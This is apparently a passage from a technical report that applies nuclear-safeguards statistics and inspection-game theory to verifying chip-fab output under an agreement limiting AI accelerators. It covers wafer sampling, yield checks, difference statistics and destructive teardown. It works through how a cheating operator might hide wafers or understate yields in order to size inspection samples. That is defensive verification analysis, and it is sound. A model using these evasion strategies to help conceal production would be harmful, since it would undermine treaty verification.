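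The sample is so large because four emptied assemblies are hard to find among 2,500. If inspectors knew that the diverter had taken one pin from each of 384 assemblies, 15 measurements with the most sensitive instrument would be enough. But the diverter could instead take 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies, just below what the camera can detect, so inspectors have to use that instrument on as many as 379. In a fab, an operator who knew what a wafer photograph could show might likewise make undeclared dies look just similar enough to declared ones to pass. Inspectors should therefore assume that the photograph would reveal nothing when they calculate how many wafers to examine closely.

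## How a cheating operator would place hidden wafers

An operator could hide wafers in whole lots, scatter them one to a lot or concentrate them in a single process. Its choice would depend on the inspectors' sampling plan, which the inspectors would design with these options in mind. Analysts have used mathematical models called inspection games to study this kind of contest since about 1961, first for a nuclear test ban and later for nuclear safeguards (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996, *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament*). The theory is well established, but its application to the model fab is an illustrative calculation.

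### Players, payoffs and mixed strategies

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, uses ticket checks on Munich's public transport as an example. Suppose, for illustration, that a ticket costs €3, the fine for traveling without one is €60, and each check costs the transport company €1. Nobody would have a reason to pay if the company never checked, but if it checked everyone, everyone would pay and the checks would bring in no fines. The company does better to check at random. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, in which a player sets the probability of each action and leaves the choice to chance.

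If the company checks 5% of passengers, traveling without a ticket costs €3 on average, the same as buying one, so passengers gain nothing by changing their behavior. If one passenger in 60 has no ticket, the average check brings in €1, the same as it costs, so the company gains nothing by checking more or less. Together, these strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

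In 1997, Munich's treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus found that the city's figures roughly matched the checking rate in the model. He suggests, as one explanation for the shortfall, that the checks were not purely random because habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors in time.

### Dresher's assembly line

*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) addresses a problem close to the fab problem. In this study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, an inspector may examine a fixed number of items, such as those from an assembly line under a limit on military production. Dresher allowed that someone might tamper with the whole collection to make a violation harder to detect.

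In the basic model, items arrive one after another, and the operator sees each inspection as it happens and can cheat on at most one item. In the smallest interesting case, a fab finishes two lots in turn and the inspector can examine only one. The inspector scores 1 for catching a hidden lot, −1 if a hidden lot gets through and 0 if the operator never cheats. The game is zero-sum, so the operator's score is the opposite of the inspector's.

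The solution starts from the second lot. If the inspector has already used the inspection, the operator can cheat safely, and the inspector scores −1. If the inspector still has it, the operator stays honest, and the inspector scores 0. These results complete the table of the inspector's scores for decisions about the first lot:

| | Operator is honest on the first lot | Operator cheats on the first lot |
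|---|---|---|
| Inspector examines the first lot | −1 | 1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 | −1 |

Suppose the inspector examines the first lot with probability p. The inspector's average score is then −p if the operator is honest on that lot and p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, if the operator cheats. The operator will choose whichever is worse for the inspector, so the inspector does best by making the two equal. That gives p = 1/3 and an average score of −1/3. By the same reasoning, the operator should cheat on the first lot with probability 1/3. With these strategies, the operator gets a hidden lot through four times in nine, is caught once in nine and stays honest four times in nine.

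The inspector waits two-thirds of the time because the operator is watching and can do what it likes with the second lot once the inspection is over. Inspectors can remove this advantage by waiting until both lots are finished and on the declared list, then drawing one at random. An operator who had hidden wafers in one of them would have an even chance of being caught, and its average score would fall from 1/3 to zero. This is a good reason to sample from a list of finished wafers instead of inspecting lots as they come off the line.

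*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends Dresher's model to an operator who may cheat several times. As long as the penalty for each violation is proportional to the reward for it, the inspector's best strategy does not depend on how many violations the operator plans. The inspector can therefore use it without knowing whether earlier violations went undetected. If getting caught ends the game but carries no further penalty, the inspector should choose inspection periods by simple random sampling, the method behind the IAEA formula, which makes every possible combination of periods equally likely.

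### Dividing the sample among strata

An operator can also choose which strata to hide wafers in. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) models and solves data verification as a game because the inspected party can manipulate its data strategically. With several strata, the operator decides how much of the goal quantity to hide in each, and the inspectors decide how many items to test in each. The inspectors look for the minimax division of tests, which minimizes the operator's best chance of escape.

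The IAEA manual gives a solution for the case where every test costs the same. As before, stratum k has N_k items that each contain an amount x_k, M is the goal quantity and β is the accepted chance of a miss. Let T be the total amount in all strata. The total sample is

n = ln β / ln(1 − M/T)

and inspectors divide it among the strata in proportion to N_k x_k, the amount each one contains. A hidden kilogram of uranium then carries nearly the same risk of discovery in every stratum, so the operator gains almost nothing by moving it.

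In the manual's fuel plant, T is 502,400 kg, M is 1,500 kg and β is 0.05. For the stratum with the most valuable items, the minimax division gives a sample of 479 items, compared with 470 from the simple IAEA formula. For the second stratum it gives 477 instead of 475, and for the other five it gives the same sample sizes after rounding.

The two methods give nearly the same sample sizes because each item contains only a small part of the goal quantity. Let y = (x_k/M) ln(1/β). The simple formula is n_k = N_k(1 − e^(−y)), and the minimax sample is very nearly N_k y. When y is small, 1 − e^(−y) is almost equal to y. In the first stratum, where an item contains 20 kg, y is 0.0399 and 1 − e^(−y) is 0.0392, so the samples differ by about 2%. The difference is smaller in the second stratum, where an item contains 5 kg.

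A wafer in the model fab carries only about a thousandth of the goal quantity, so the simple formula and the minimax division agree even more closely. Both give 31, 46 and 16 wafers for the fab's three process versions. Inspectors can therefore use the simple formula without solving a game and still be protected if the operator splits its hidden wafers among strata.

The manual also covers strata where tests cost different amounts. Once the parties have fixed M and β, the approximate minimax samples do not depend on these costs. If inspectors tested less where testing is expensive, an operator who knew this would hide its wafers there.

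### One wafer from many lots, or every wafer from a few

Inspectors can use the same approach to decide how to sample lots. In the table, they choose between two of the samples already compared, and the operator chooses between the two placements of 1,000 hidden wafers.

| | Operator fills 40 lots | Operator spreads wafers over 1,000 lots |
|---|---|---|
| One wafer from each of 90 lots | 90% | 90% |
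| All 25 wafers from each of 4 lots | 10% | 98% |

A cheating operator can fill whole lots with hidden wafers or spread them across many lots. If it expects inspectors to check whole lots, filling lots is safer, because it cuts the risk of being caught from 98% to 10%. If it expects them to check one wafer per lot, the two placements are equally risky. Inspectors do best to check one wafer from each of many lots if the operator fills lots, and to check whole lots if it spreads the wafers out.

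In equilibrium, the inspectors take one wafer per lot. The operator can use either placement, but it must fill lots at least one time in 11. If it filled them less often, the inspectors would do better by checking whole lots. (The two figures of 90% are rounded. With the exact figures, the inspectors would also check whole lots, but less than 1% of the time.)

Inspectors who occasionally check whole lots, hoping to catch a careless operator, would risk more than they could gain. If they did so at random in one month out of ten, the chance of detecting hidden wafers spread across many lots would rise by less than one percentage point, to 90.8%, while the chance of detecting hidden wafers that fill whole lots would fall to 82%.

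Negotiators could use this kind of calculation to compare draft agreements. *The Upper Risk of an Inspection Agreement* treats a treaty proposal's inspection rules as a zero-sum game and evaluates the proposal by the game's value, which is the average result when both sides play well. If the payoff is the chance of a miss, testing one wafer from each lot in the model fab would have a value of about 10%. Testing every wafer in four lots would have a value of about 90%, even though inspectors would test ten more wafers.

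### When cheating stops paying

So far, the operator has already decided to cheat and only wants to avoid detection. Whether inspections would deter it depends on what it could gain and lose. Avenhaus gives honest behavior a payoff of zero, undetected cheating a gain of d and detected cheating a penalty of b. If the detection probability is P, cheating brings d(1 − P) − bP on average. Honesty is the better choice when

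P > d/(d + b)

The table shows the threshold for several ratios of gain to penalty. It also shows how many wafers inspectors would have to sample in the model fab to reach each threshold if the operator had hidden 1,000.

| Gain divided by penalty | Detection probability at which cheating stops paying | Wafers to sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 9 |
| 1 | 50% | 28 |
| 3 | 75% | 56 |
| 9 | 90% | 92 |
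| 20 | 95% | 122 |

The IAEA's low, medium and high verification levels would therefore deter an operator whose gain was less than one quarter, one and nine times the penalty, respectively. A heavier penalty can replace some of the sampling. If the gain were nine times the original penalty, doubling the penalty would reduce the detection probability needed to deter cheating from 90% to 82%, and the sample from 92 wafers to 69.

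An inspection that deters a large violation may still leave a small one worthwhile. Suppose the penalty is fixed, the gain is proportional to the number of hidden wafers, and hiding 1,000 wafers would gain an operator five times the penalty. If inspectors sample 92 wafers, hiding 1,000 is unprofitable on average. But an operator who hid only 250 would have a 56% chance of escaping detection and would gain 1.25 times the penalty if it did, for an average profit of about a quarter of the penalty. Inspectors would have to sample about 200 wafers to make violations of every size unprofitable. If the penalty shrank in proportion to the violation, very small violations would always be profitable, because inspectors would hardly ever find them.

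False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they make honesty less attractive. Suppose the gain from cheating equals the penalty for being caught, an honest fab has a 20% chance of a false alarm, and a false alarm does it half as much harm as the penalty would. An honest fab then loses the equivalent of a tenth of the penalty on average, and the detection probability needed to deter cheating rises from 50% to 55%.

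Avenhaus notes that officials often criticize game theorists for assuming that a state might break an agreement it has ratified. He replies that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what would happen if it cheated.

### Why announcing the rule helps inspectors

In a zero-sum game, the inspector gains whatever the operator loses. Avenhaus and Canty (2009) ask in *Inspector Leadership* whether this model is justified. An inspector would normally rather have an honest operator than catch a cheating one, because even a detected violation means the agreement has failed to prevent cheating.

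The game theorist Michael Maschler added this preference to Dresher's game in the 1960s. In the two-lot example, suppose the inspector now scores −0.5 for catching a hidden lot and all other scores, including the operator's, stay the same. If both sides choose in secret, the formulas in *Recursive Inspection Games* show that the operator cheats on the first lot two times in three and the inspector's average score is −2/3.

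In Maschler's solution, known as inspector leadership, the inspector announces the probability of an inspection and commits to it. At a probability of 1/3, honesty and cheating on the first lot are equally good for the operator. If the inspector announces a slightly higher probability, honesty becomes strictly better, so the operator doesn't cheat on the first lot. The inspector's average score rises to almost −1/3, while the operator does about as well as before. The inspector still loses on average because the operator can cheat on the second lot after seeing the only inspection used on the first.

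The announcement works only if the inspector can't go back on it. Once the operator is sure to be honest on the first lot, the inspector would rather save the inspection for the second. An operator that expected this would cheat on the first lot. Von Stengel therefore describes the inspector using a roulette wheel or other randomizing device whose probabilities others can verify. The operator can't make a similar announcement, since it has promised not to cheat at all. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, also consider it reasonable in arms control that only the inspector may announce a mixed strategy.

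Commitment matters even more when false alarms are possible. An inspector who was certain a fab was honest would prefer not to test, because testing could only produce a false alarm. The operator would then have an incentive to cheat. In Avenhaus's model, an inspector who always tests and credibly announces the false alarm probability can make honest behavior an equilibrium again. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) reaches a similar conclusion for inspections over time in which the inspector tells the other side its procedures.

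These results are a reason to publish the whole sampling rule for a fab, including the division into strata and the rule of one wafer per lot, but not which wafers will be chosen. The agreement should require inspectors to check the full sample even after years of clean results.

### How well the assumptions fit a fab

The results of an inspection game depend heavily on its assumptions. In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2010) count 36 possible models for unannounced inspections of nuclear plants alone. The models differ in how the two sides plan, when inspections can take place, how urgent detection is and what errors can occur.

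Inspectors are unlikely to know an operator's real payoffs. Ward and Schneider (2016), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization*, modeled inspections of a uranium enrichment plant and varied the value that the cheating state placed on the quantity and quality of the material. The best strategies for both sides were sensitive to these values. Similarly, one government might want 30,000 accelerators to train a large model, while another might want only 3,000 for a military project. This uncertainty affects the deterrence thresholds much more than it affects the sample size. Once the parties have set a goal quantity, inspectors can calculate the sample size needed to detect that many hidden chips 90% of the time, without knowing why the operator wants them.

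The assumption of a rational operator also matters mainly for deterrence, since taking one wafer per lot works wherever the hidden wafers are. A government that underestimated the risk of detection, or cared little about the penalty, might cheat even when the calculation implied that it should not.

Collusion would be more damaging. If an inspector told the operator which wafers the team would draw, the operator could keep hidden wafers out of the sample. With a 5% chance of such a leak, the sample of 92 would have an overall detection probability of about 86%, and inspectors would need 118 wafers to restore it to 90%. If the chance of a leak were above 10%, no sample that the operator could evade in this way would reach 90%. It would be better to choose the wafers so late, and by such a method, that nobody could know the selection in advance.

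Practical limits on where the operator can place hidden wafers would probably help the inspectors. If the undeclared chip has its own design, the fab needs a separate set of masks for it. To put one hidden wafer in each of 1,000 lots from the start, the fab would have to change masks partway through each lot at every layer that differed. With 25 such layers, this would add at least 25,000 mask changes a month, which would slow production and leave a conspicuous pattern in the machine logs. Putting the hidden wafers in 40 full lots would require no mask changes within a lot. The operator could then use a sorting machine to spread the finished wafers among other lots, but it would have to falsify the records of about 1,000 lots.

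Hiding wafers in whole lots is therefore probably easiest, which is another reason to take one wafer per lot. Inspectors should not reduce the sample just because some placements look impractical, since the operator knows its scheduling software and machines better than they do.

The operator also has to find machine time for the hidden wafers. If the fab is at full capacity, making 1,000 hidden wafers a month means making 1,000 fewer declared ones. An operator who listed the hidden wafers as phone chips would have 1,000 fewer wafers of phone chips to deliver than it listed, and inspectors could look for the shortfall in shipping records or ask customers about it.

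The operator also has to consider how many people would know. Engineers who prepare the masks, schedule the lots or analyze the probe tests might notice an undeclared product, and an operator who spread the wafers widely would probably have to involve more of them. If 50 people knew and each independently had a 1% chance of telling the inspectors, the chance that at least one would tell them would be 39%. With 200 people, it would be 87%. But employees would not act independently, and a government could intimidate all of them at once, so inspectors shouldn't rely on these figures when they set the sample size.

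## Yes-or-no tests, measurements and small falsifications of production figures

An operator can also hide output by making exactly what it declared and understating the yield. If the model fab's operator reported a yield of 48% when the true yield was 50%, it would hide 48,000 working dies a month, well above the goal quantity of 30,000. That is only 1.2 dies per wafer. Yields vary so much between fabs and over time that a figure two percentage points lower would hardly look odd.

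Inspectors need measurements as well as yes-or-no tests to detect small falsifications of production figures. The methods are well established in nuclear safeguards, where an operator might remove a little material from many containers. The numbers given here for fabs are illustrative calculations, and several depend on an assumption about how repeatable a fab's electrical tests are.

### Three sizes of defect

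The IAEA glossary defines a defect as a statistically significant difference between what the operator declared and what inspectors measure. In a gross defect, all or most of the declared material is missing from an item; in a partial defect, some fraction remains; and in a bias defect, only a small fraction is missing. The table pairs each defect size with the nuclear test Geist gives for it and a possible counterpart in a fab.

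| Defect | Nuclear test | Counterpart in a fab | Possible test in a fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | A quick radiation measurement: is there any nuclear material? | A wafer of the wrong product | Compare one exposure field with the declared design |
| Partial | A radiation measurement of the amount, accurate to between 1% and 10% | A wafer with some undeclared dies among the declared ones | Compare many fields |
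| Bias | Laboratory analysis of a small sample, accurate to better than 1% | A yield understated by a die or so on every wafer | Repeat the probe test and count the working dies |

The most precise test of nuclear material uses up some of it, but a wafer is still usable after repeated probe tests. A fab could therefore allow more of its most precise measurements than a nuclear plant can, if inspectors trusted the equipment.

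Inspectors can reduce the result of a variables test to a yes or no, as in an attributes test, or keep it as a measurement. Suppose the operator declares 29 good dies on a wafer and inspectors count 30. If they allow a discrepancy of up to three dies, the wafer passes and they learn nothing more from it. If they keep the number, the extra die goes into an average, where many small differences in the same direction would stand out.

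An operator who falsifies each item only slightly has to falsify more items. Inspectors looking for small defects can therefore test fewer items, but they need a more precise test. The IAEA manual turns this into a sample size for variables tests read as yes or no:

n = N(1 − β^(γx/M)), rounded up

As before, N is the number of items, x the amount in each, M the goal quantity and β the accepted chance of a miss. The new term, γ, is the largest share of an item that someone could remove without the quick test detecting it. The manual suggests setting γ at about four times the quick test's relative error.

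In the manual's store of 12,000 uranium items, inspectors had to check 470 for a 95% chance of finding one of 75 emptied ones. If the quick test has an error of 5%, γ is 0.2, so a diverter could take at most 4 kg of the 20 kg in each item without the test detecting it. Taking 1,500 kg, the amount in 75 full items, would then mean falsifying at least 375 items, so inspectors would need only 96 of the more accurate measurements for the same chance of detection.

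### Dividing one sample among several tests

The IAEA often combines these tests in a nested plan, which divides one sample among two or three methods and uses as few of the most precise measurements as possible. Geist gives an example with 200 items of 5 kg each, a goal of 75 kg and a detection probability of 50%. A diverter would have to empty 15 items to reach the goal, and the usual formula then gives a sample of ten. The IAEA's software divides the ten into six gross-defect measurements, three partial-defect measurements with an error of 5%, and one bias-defect measurement with an error of 1%.

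A direct calculation shows why a single precise measurement can be enough. If the diverter emptied 15 items, any of the ten measurements could reveal an empty one, and the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 55%. If the diverter took half the material from each of 30 items, the six quick tests might miss it, but the other four measurements would still have about a 48% chance of including one of the 30. If the diverter took 7.5% from all 200 items, even the partial-defect test would probably miss it, but the laboratory analysis would reveal it in whichever item the inspectors had chosen.

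Inspectors could plan the model fab's tests in the same way, giving a quick test to the 92 wafers needed to find 1,000 wholly hidden ones. Suppose this test reliably detected any wafer on which at least a third of the dies were undeclared. An operator who stayed just below that level would gain about ten good dies per wafer and would need about 3,000 wafers. Inspectors would then need to examine every field on only 31 of the 92.

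The method has to be changed for yields. The operator could hide 30,000 dies by understating every wafer's yield by an average of only 0.75 dies. Any wafer the inspectors picked would have a false yield figure, but no probe test could reliably show a discrepancy that small on one wafer, so inspectors have to combine the results from several.

### Why each wafer needs its own declared count

Inspectors could check a declared yield by drawing a sample of wafers, counting the good dies on them and comparing the average with the one declared for the whole fab. But yields normally vary from wafer to wafer, so the sample's average would differ somewhat from the fab's even if the operator were honest.

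Let σ be the standard deviation of good dies per wafer and Δ the understatement per wafer. The average of n wafers has a standard deviation of σ/√n. For a false alarm probability of 1%, inspectors should raise an alarm only if their average exceeds the declared one by more than 2.33σ/√n. For a 90% chance of detection, Δ must exceed that threshold by another 1.28σ/√n. Therefore

n = (3.61σ/Δ)², rounded up

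If the number of good dies varies by six from wafer to wafer and the operator understates each wafer's count by 1.2, inspectors need to sample 326 wafers to detect the understatement. They would need 834 to detect an understatement at the goal quantity. With only the 92 wafers they had already drawn to look for the wrong product, they would have a 34% chance of detecting the 48,000 hidden dies.

Inspectors can do much better if the operator declares a count for every wafer. They can then repeat the probe test on a sampled wafer and compare the result with that wafer's declared count. An unusually good or bad wafer shifts both figures equally, so the difference between them stays the same. According to the IAEA manual, variation between nuclear items likewise has no effect when inspectors compare each measured value with the operator's value for that item, but it could be a major source of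 error if the operator has no such values.

The remaining error comes from the two probe tests. Most dies clearly work or clearly don't, and only borderline ones are likely to pass one test and fail the other. If the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation (σ) of one die rather than six, inspectors need ten wafers instead of 326 to detect the 48,000 hidden dies, and 24 instead of 834 to detect 30,000.

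The inspectors' task would be about 36 times larger if an operator declared only a monthly average instead of each wafer's good-die count. This is a strong reason to include the count for each wafer on the declared list.

### The difference statistic

Nuclear inspectors combine these comparisons in the difference statistic, D. They subtract each measured value from the declared one, average the differences and multiply by the number of items in the stratum:

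D = N × (sum of declared − measured values)/n

Every item is equally likely to enter the sample, so the average difference in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the average difference in the stratum, and multiplying it by N estimates the total falsification. D tends to be positive when someone has removed material from a nuclear store, because the declared amount exceeds the measured one, and negative when a fab understates its yield.

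To judge whether D is too far from zero, inspectors need its standard deviation. Let r be the random error of one difference, which changes from item to item, and s the systematic error, which is the same for all items in an inspection. Each r or s combines the operator's error with the inspectors'. Averaging n differences divides the variance of the random part by n but leaves the systematic part unchanged, so

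variance of D = N²(r²/n + s²)

According to Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty*, this is the standard formula if errors do not grow with the size of the item. They also derive a version for errors proportional to the amount measured, which gives a standard deviation 15% larger in one example where the items vary widely in size.

Suppose inspectors repeat the probe test on ten of the model fab's wafers, with a random error of one die and no systematic error. The standard deviation of D is then 40,000/√10, or about 12,600 dies. For a 1% false alarm probability, they raise an alarm if D is below about −29,400. If the operator has hidden 48,000 dies by understating all the yields equally, D averages −48,000 and the inspectors raise an alarm 93% of the time.

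The IAEA manual describes what looks like a real case, a shipment of 22 cylinders of low-enriched uranium. The sender and receiver both measured every cylinder, and the sender's total of about 2,116 pounds of uranium-235 was 3.48 pounds below the receiver's. This difference was not suspicious, because measurement errors alone gave it a standard deviation of 3.82 pounds.

### Combining D with tests of single wafers

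D works best when the operator has falsified many items by a small amount each. The manual cites a proof that it is the best possible statistic for detecting an equal falsification of every item. If the operator instead falsifies a few items heavily, most of the differences come from honestly reported items and dilute the few large ones, so a test that checks each item separately works better.

The table shows both tests on 92 wafers in the model fab. In each row, the operator hides 30,000 dies by understating yields, but spreads them over a different number of wafers. The random error is one die, there is no systematic error, and each test has a 1% false alarm probability for the fab as a whole.

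| Wafers with false counts | Good dies hidden on each | Detection by testing wafers singly | Detection by D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0.75 on average | 14% | over 99% |
| 10,000 | 3 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 3,000 | 10 | over 99% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 90% | 86% |

If inspectors used only the single-wafer test, the operator could easily evade detection by falsifying figures as in the top row. Using both tests would give inspectors at least about a 90% chance of detection in every row, even with the 1% false alarm probability split equally between the tests. They would need no more wafers than they already need to find the wrong product, but they would have to repeat the probe test on all 92.

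For single-item tests, Burr and colleagues describe an alarm threshold of three standard deviations. A truthfully reported wafer would exceed it only about once in 740 tests, but with 92 wafers the chance of at least one false alarm is about 12%. To keep that chance at 1% for the whole fab, inspectors would have to raise the threshold to about 3.7 standard deviations, the value used in the table.

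IAEA inspection plans have traditionally relied on testing items one at a time. Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2023), in *The effectiveness of sampling plans*, analyze plans that add the D statistic because it is better at detecting bias defects, and ask whether adding it would let inspectors take smaller samples. Krieger and Avenhaus (2019), in *Optimal Tests for Verification Sampling Plans*, examine two alternatives to the usual plan.

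Neither test can make up for poor measurements. In one set of simulations by Burr and colleagues, inspectors measured 30 of 200 items with large errors. When the operator had falsified 20 items, both tests had a 17% chance of detection. When it had falsified 40, the chance was 6% for single-item tests and 14% for D.

### The limit set by systematic error

More measurements reduce random error but not systematic error. If the inspectors' tester is slightly more lenient than the operator's, it will pass extra dies on every wafer, and an honest fab will appear to understate its yield no matter how many wafers the inspectors test on that machine.

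The next table shows how quickly this becomes a problem. It gives the number of wafers inspectors need for a 90% chance of detection with D and a 1% false alarm probability. The random error is again one die, and the operator spreads the falsification evenly over all wafers.

| Systematic error (dies per wafer, one standard deviation) | Wafers to detect 48,000 hidden dies | Wafers to detect 30,000 hidden dies |
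|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 312 |
| 0.3 | 49 | impossible (57% at most) |
| 0.4 | impossible (75% at most) | impossible (33% at most) |

With an error of 0.3 dies, or 1% of a wafer's 30 good dies, inspectors would have only a 57% chance of detecting the goal quantity even if they tested all 40,000 wafers. If the parties want to verify yields at all, they should probably spend more on calibration than on larger samples.

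Nuclear inspectors face the same limit. In the IAEA manual's uranium fuel plant, D has a standard deviation of 293 kg of uranium. Random errors contribute only 22% of the variance, so eliminating them would only reduce the standard deviation to 258 kg. According to the manual, systematic error can make a chosen detection probability unachievable, in which case inspectors have to accept a lower one.

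Some systematic errors average out if inspectors vary the equipment. In the same example, the inspectors send samples to as many as four laboratories, each with its own small bias. This more than halves the variance from laboratory bias compared with using one laboratory. Fab inspectors could divide their wafers among several testers in the same way. They could also run reference wafers with known results on each tester and correct for the difference, though the IAEA glossary notes that some unknown bias always remains after correction.

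Inspectors could also repeat the test on the operator's own machine. The comparison would be very precise, because errors common to both counts cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. But the operator could make its machine repeat the false count, so inspectors would have to choose between a tester they can trust and one that agrees closely with the operator's. They might use their own tester for most wafers and run a few on both machines to measure the difference between them.

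### How reliable the calculated probabilities are

All these figures assume that inspectors know how large the measurement errors are. In practice, inspectors estimate them from earlier inspections, and Burr and colleagues find that with too little earlier data, they can badly misjudge how many items to measure. In one simulated case, the correct number was 22, but estimates based on only four earlier pairs of measurements were typically off by about 13. With more data, they were typically off by six to eight. A new inspection regime for fabs would have no earlier data, so inspectors would have to begin by testing some wafers repeatedly on different machines.

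In *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions Via Stochastic Simulation*, Gazze, Aghara and colleagues (2021) simulated inspections to check the common assumptions that a diverter takes the same amount from every falsified item and that measurement errors follow a normal distribution. When they dropped the assumption of equal defects, the effectiveness of partial-defect tests became considerably more complicated. They checked the assumption of normal errors using data from a handheld radiation detector that had measured reactor fuel elements as plates were removed one by one. Inspectors could run a similar trial in a fab by preparing wafers with one, five or 20 undeclared dies and recording how often each test detected them.

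Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Approach to Inspection Evaluation*, simulate many random inspections, calculate the detection probability in each and average the results. This method is useful when the operator mixes several kinds of falsification and no simple formula applies.

Fab inspectors should report a plan's lowest detection probability across the operator's possible strategies, not the average. The IAEA does this, according to *Statistical Analysis Of Convergence And Error Propagation In Stochastic Model* (Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues, 2021). It calculates the detection probability for a range of cases, from a few gross defects to many bias defects, and reports the lowest. In the table for 92 wafers, inspectors would report 14% for a plan that tested wafers only singly, even though it does very well in the other rows.

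### Balancing wafers and dies

Inspectors can extend the stock balance for wafers to the dies on them. If the closing stock is smaller than expected, the IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for", or MUF. A balance for good dies would have to cover both the fab and the plant that cuts and packages the dies. Inspectors would add the good dies that the operator declares after the probe test and subtract those packaged or recorded as broken.

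An operator can record the true yield and later remove dies without explaining the loss, which the IAEA calls diversion into MUF. Or it can understate the yield from the start, so that the balance closes perfectly. The glossary calls this diversion into D, because only a comparison with the inspectors' measurements can reveal it. Subtracting D from MUF accounts for both methods. The table, which leaves out measurement errors, shows this for an operator who takes 30,000 dies.

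| How the operator takes the dies | MUF | D | MUF − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes all of them after declaring the true yield | 30,000 | 0 | 30,000 |
| Hides all of them by understating the yield | 0 | −30,000 | 30,000 |
| Takes half in each way | 15,000 | −15,000 | 30,000 |

The IAEA manual describes MUF − D as the inspectors' own estimate of what is missing. The manual gives this combined figure as the preferred test statistic because an operator can split a diversion between the two methods.

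Even a large MUF does not prove cheating. The manual lists innocent explanations, including unmeasured stock, poorly modeled biases and recording mistakes. In a fab, someone might log a broken wafer twice or forget to record that a lot had been split. The manual suggests comparing a plant's MUF with past figures from plants believed to be well run, but says this is hard to do objectively.

Fabs have an advantage over many nuclear plants because wafers and dies can be counted exactly, without weighing or chemical analysis. The glossary gives an expected measurement uncertainty of 0.3% for the material balance of a uranium fuel plant and 1% for that of a plant that reprocesses plutonium. If a reprocessing plant handled 8,000 kg of plutonium in a year, 1% would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. In a fab, the uncertainty lies mostly in deciding which dies work.

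Inspectors also need to check scrap, because false scrap entries can make a balance close. Suppose the model fab starts 41,000 wafers and scraps 1,000, but the operator overstates the scrap rate by one percentage point. The operator would declare 1,410 scrapped wafers and could keep 410 good ones, with about 12,300 working dies. If the fab had to retain its scrap, inspectors who asked to see eight of the 1,410 wafers, chosen at random, would have a 90% chance of picking at least one that was not really scrap. The operator would then have to produce a convincing substitute.

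### Checking the dies that supposedly failed

The same idea might offer a simpler way to verify yields. An operator who understates the yield has to declare some working dies as failures. In the example with 48,000 hidden dies, the operator would declare 1,248,000 failed dies, of which 3.8% actually worked. If inspectors retested 60 of the declared failures, chosen at random from the whole month's output, they would have a 90% chance of finding at least one working die. If the operator hid only the goal quantity of 30,000 dies, inspectors would need to retest 95 for the same chance.

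This turns a small falsification spread over every wafer into an ordinary yes-or-no test. It also avoids much of the problem with systematic error, because a die that the operator has falsely declared as failed will usually pass by a comfortable margin, while a borderline die will not. Inspectors would need to count only dies that pass by such a margin as evidence of falsification. If 1% of honestly failed dies passed on a second try, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them 45% of the time.

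The agreement would also have to define a working die. Manufacturers often sell large chips with a few faulty sections switched off, so a die that fails the test for the best version of a product may still make a useful accelerator. An operator could truthfully declare such dies as failures under its own test limits and then package them. Inspectors should therefore count a die as working if it could perform above an agreed level, even if it fails the operator's tests.

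Inspectors should retest the dies before the fab cuts the wafers. After cutting, they could still check that the fab had kept all its failed dies. If the operator had packaged 48,000 of them, that many would be missing, unless it had replaced them with scrap from elsewhere.

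## Saving destructive tests by testing in stages

A wafer survives a photograph or a repeated probe test, but inspectors can answer some questions, such as whether the transistors under the wiring match the declared design, only by taking a die apart. If all 92 wafers drawn from the model fab each month needed such a test, laboratory time would probably limit the plan. Inspectors can reduce the number of destructive tests by testing in stages and using early results to decide how much more to test. The theory dates from the 1940s and is well established. The figures for the model fab are illustrative calculations.

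### What a destructive test costs

To take a chip apart, a laboratory removes the package, strips off one layer at a time and photographs each layer with an electron microscope. Software then joins the photographs and traces the circuit. Hensoldt Cyber's *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2026), a German report on hardware supply chains, calls the process complex, expensive, slow and only partly automated. TechInsights, a commercial laboratory, says in its service description *Industry-Leading Reverse Engineering* that a high-level teardown may take weeks and a full circuit extraction several months.

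Public research lags well behind the newest chips. In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) surveyed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering. Only four covered chips with the type of transistor introduced around 2012, and none covered the type that followed around 2022. They put the equipment's cost in the millions of dollars. In *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*, DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025) describe stripping the layers from a whole chip as a recognized challenge, particularly at 10 nm and below.

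Published prices are mostly for simpler work. HKUST SPADE Center, a university laboratory in Hong Kong, charges HK$320 (about US$41) to remove one layer from one device, but limits the service to chips with two metal layers. An advanced chip has many more, and imaging them costs far more than removing them. At one pixel per nanometer and two microseconds per pixel, a microscope would take about 50 years to image one layer of an 800 mm² accelerator die. A microscope with 91 parallel beams would still need more than six months.

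Inspectors don't need the whole circuit to tell which product a die is. At the same speed, a patch 0.1 mm square takes less than six hours. Courbon (2019) also aims for partial design information instead of a complete extraction, and rates imaging a single layer of transistors as much cheaper than the alternatives. In CASA's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, researchers looked for a few altered cells among millions and missed some changes on the smallest chips. That comparison is harder than spotting an accelerator passed off as a different processor, which would differ from the declared design almost everywhere.

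A single test can use up several dies. Hensoldt Cyber recommends one die for each stage of layer removal, and Karadağ and colleagues say perfect results require several samples of the same chip. This is a smaller problem for fab inspectors than for most laboratories, because a wafer printed with one set of masks carries 60 copies of the same die. Half of them don't work, and a failed die is usually as good as a working one for checking the layout.

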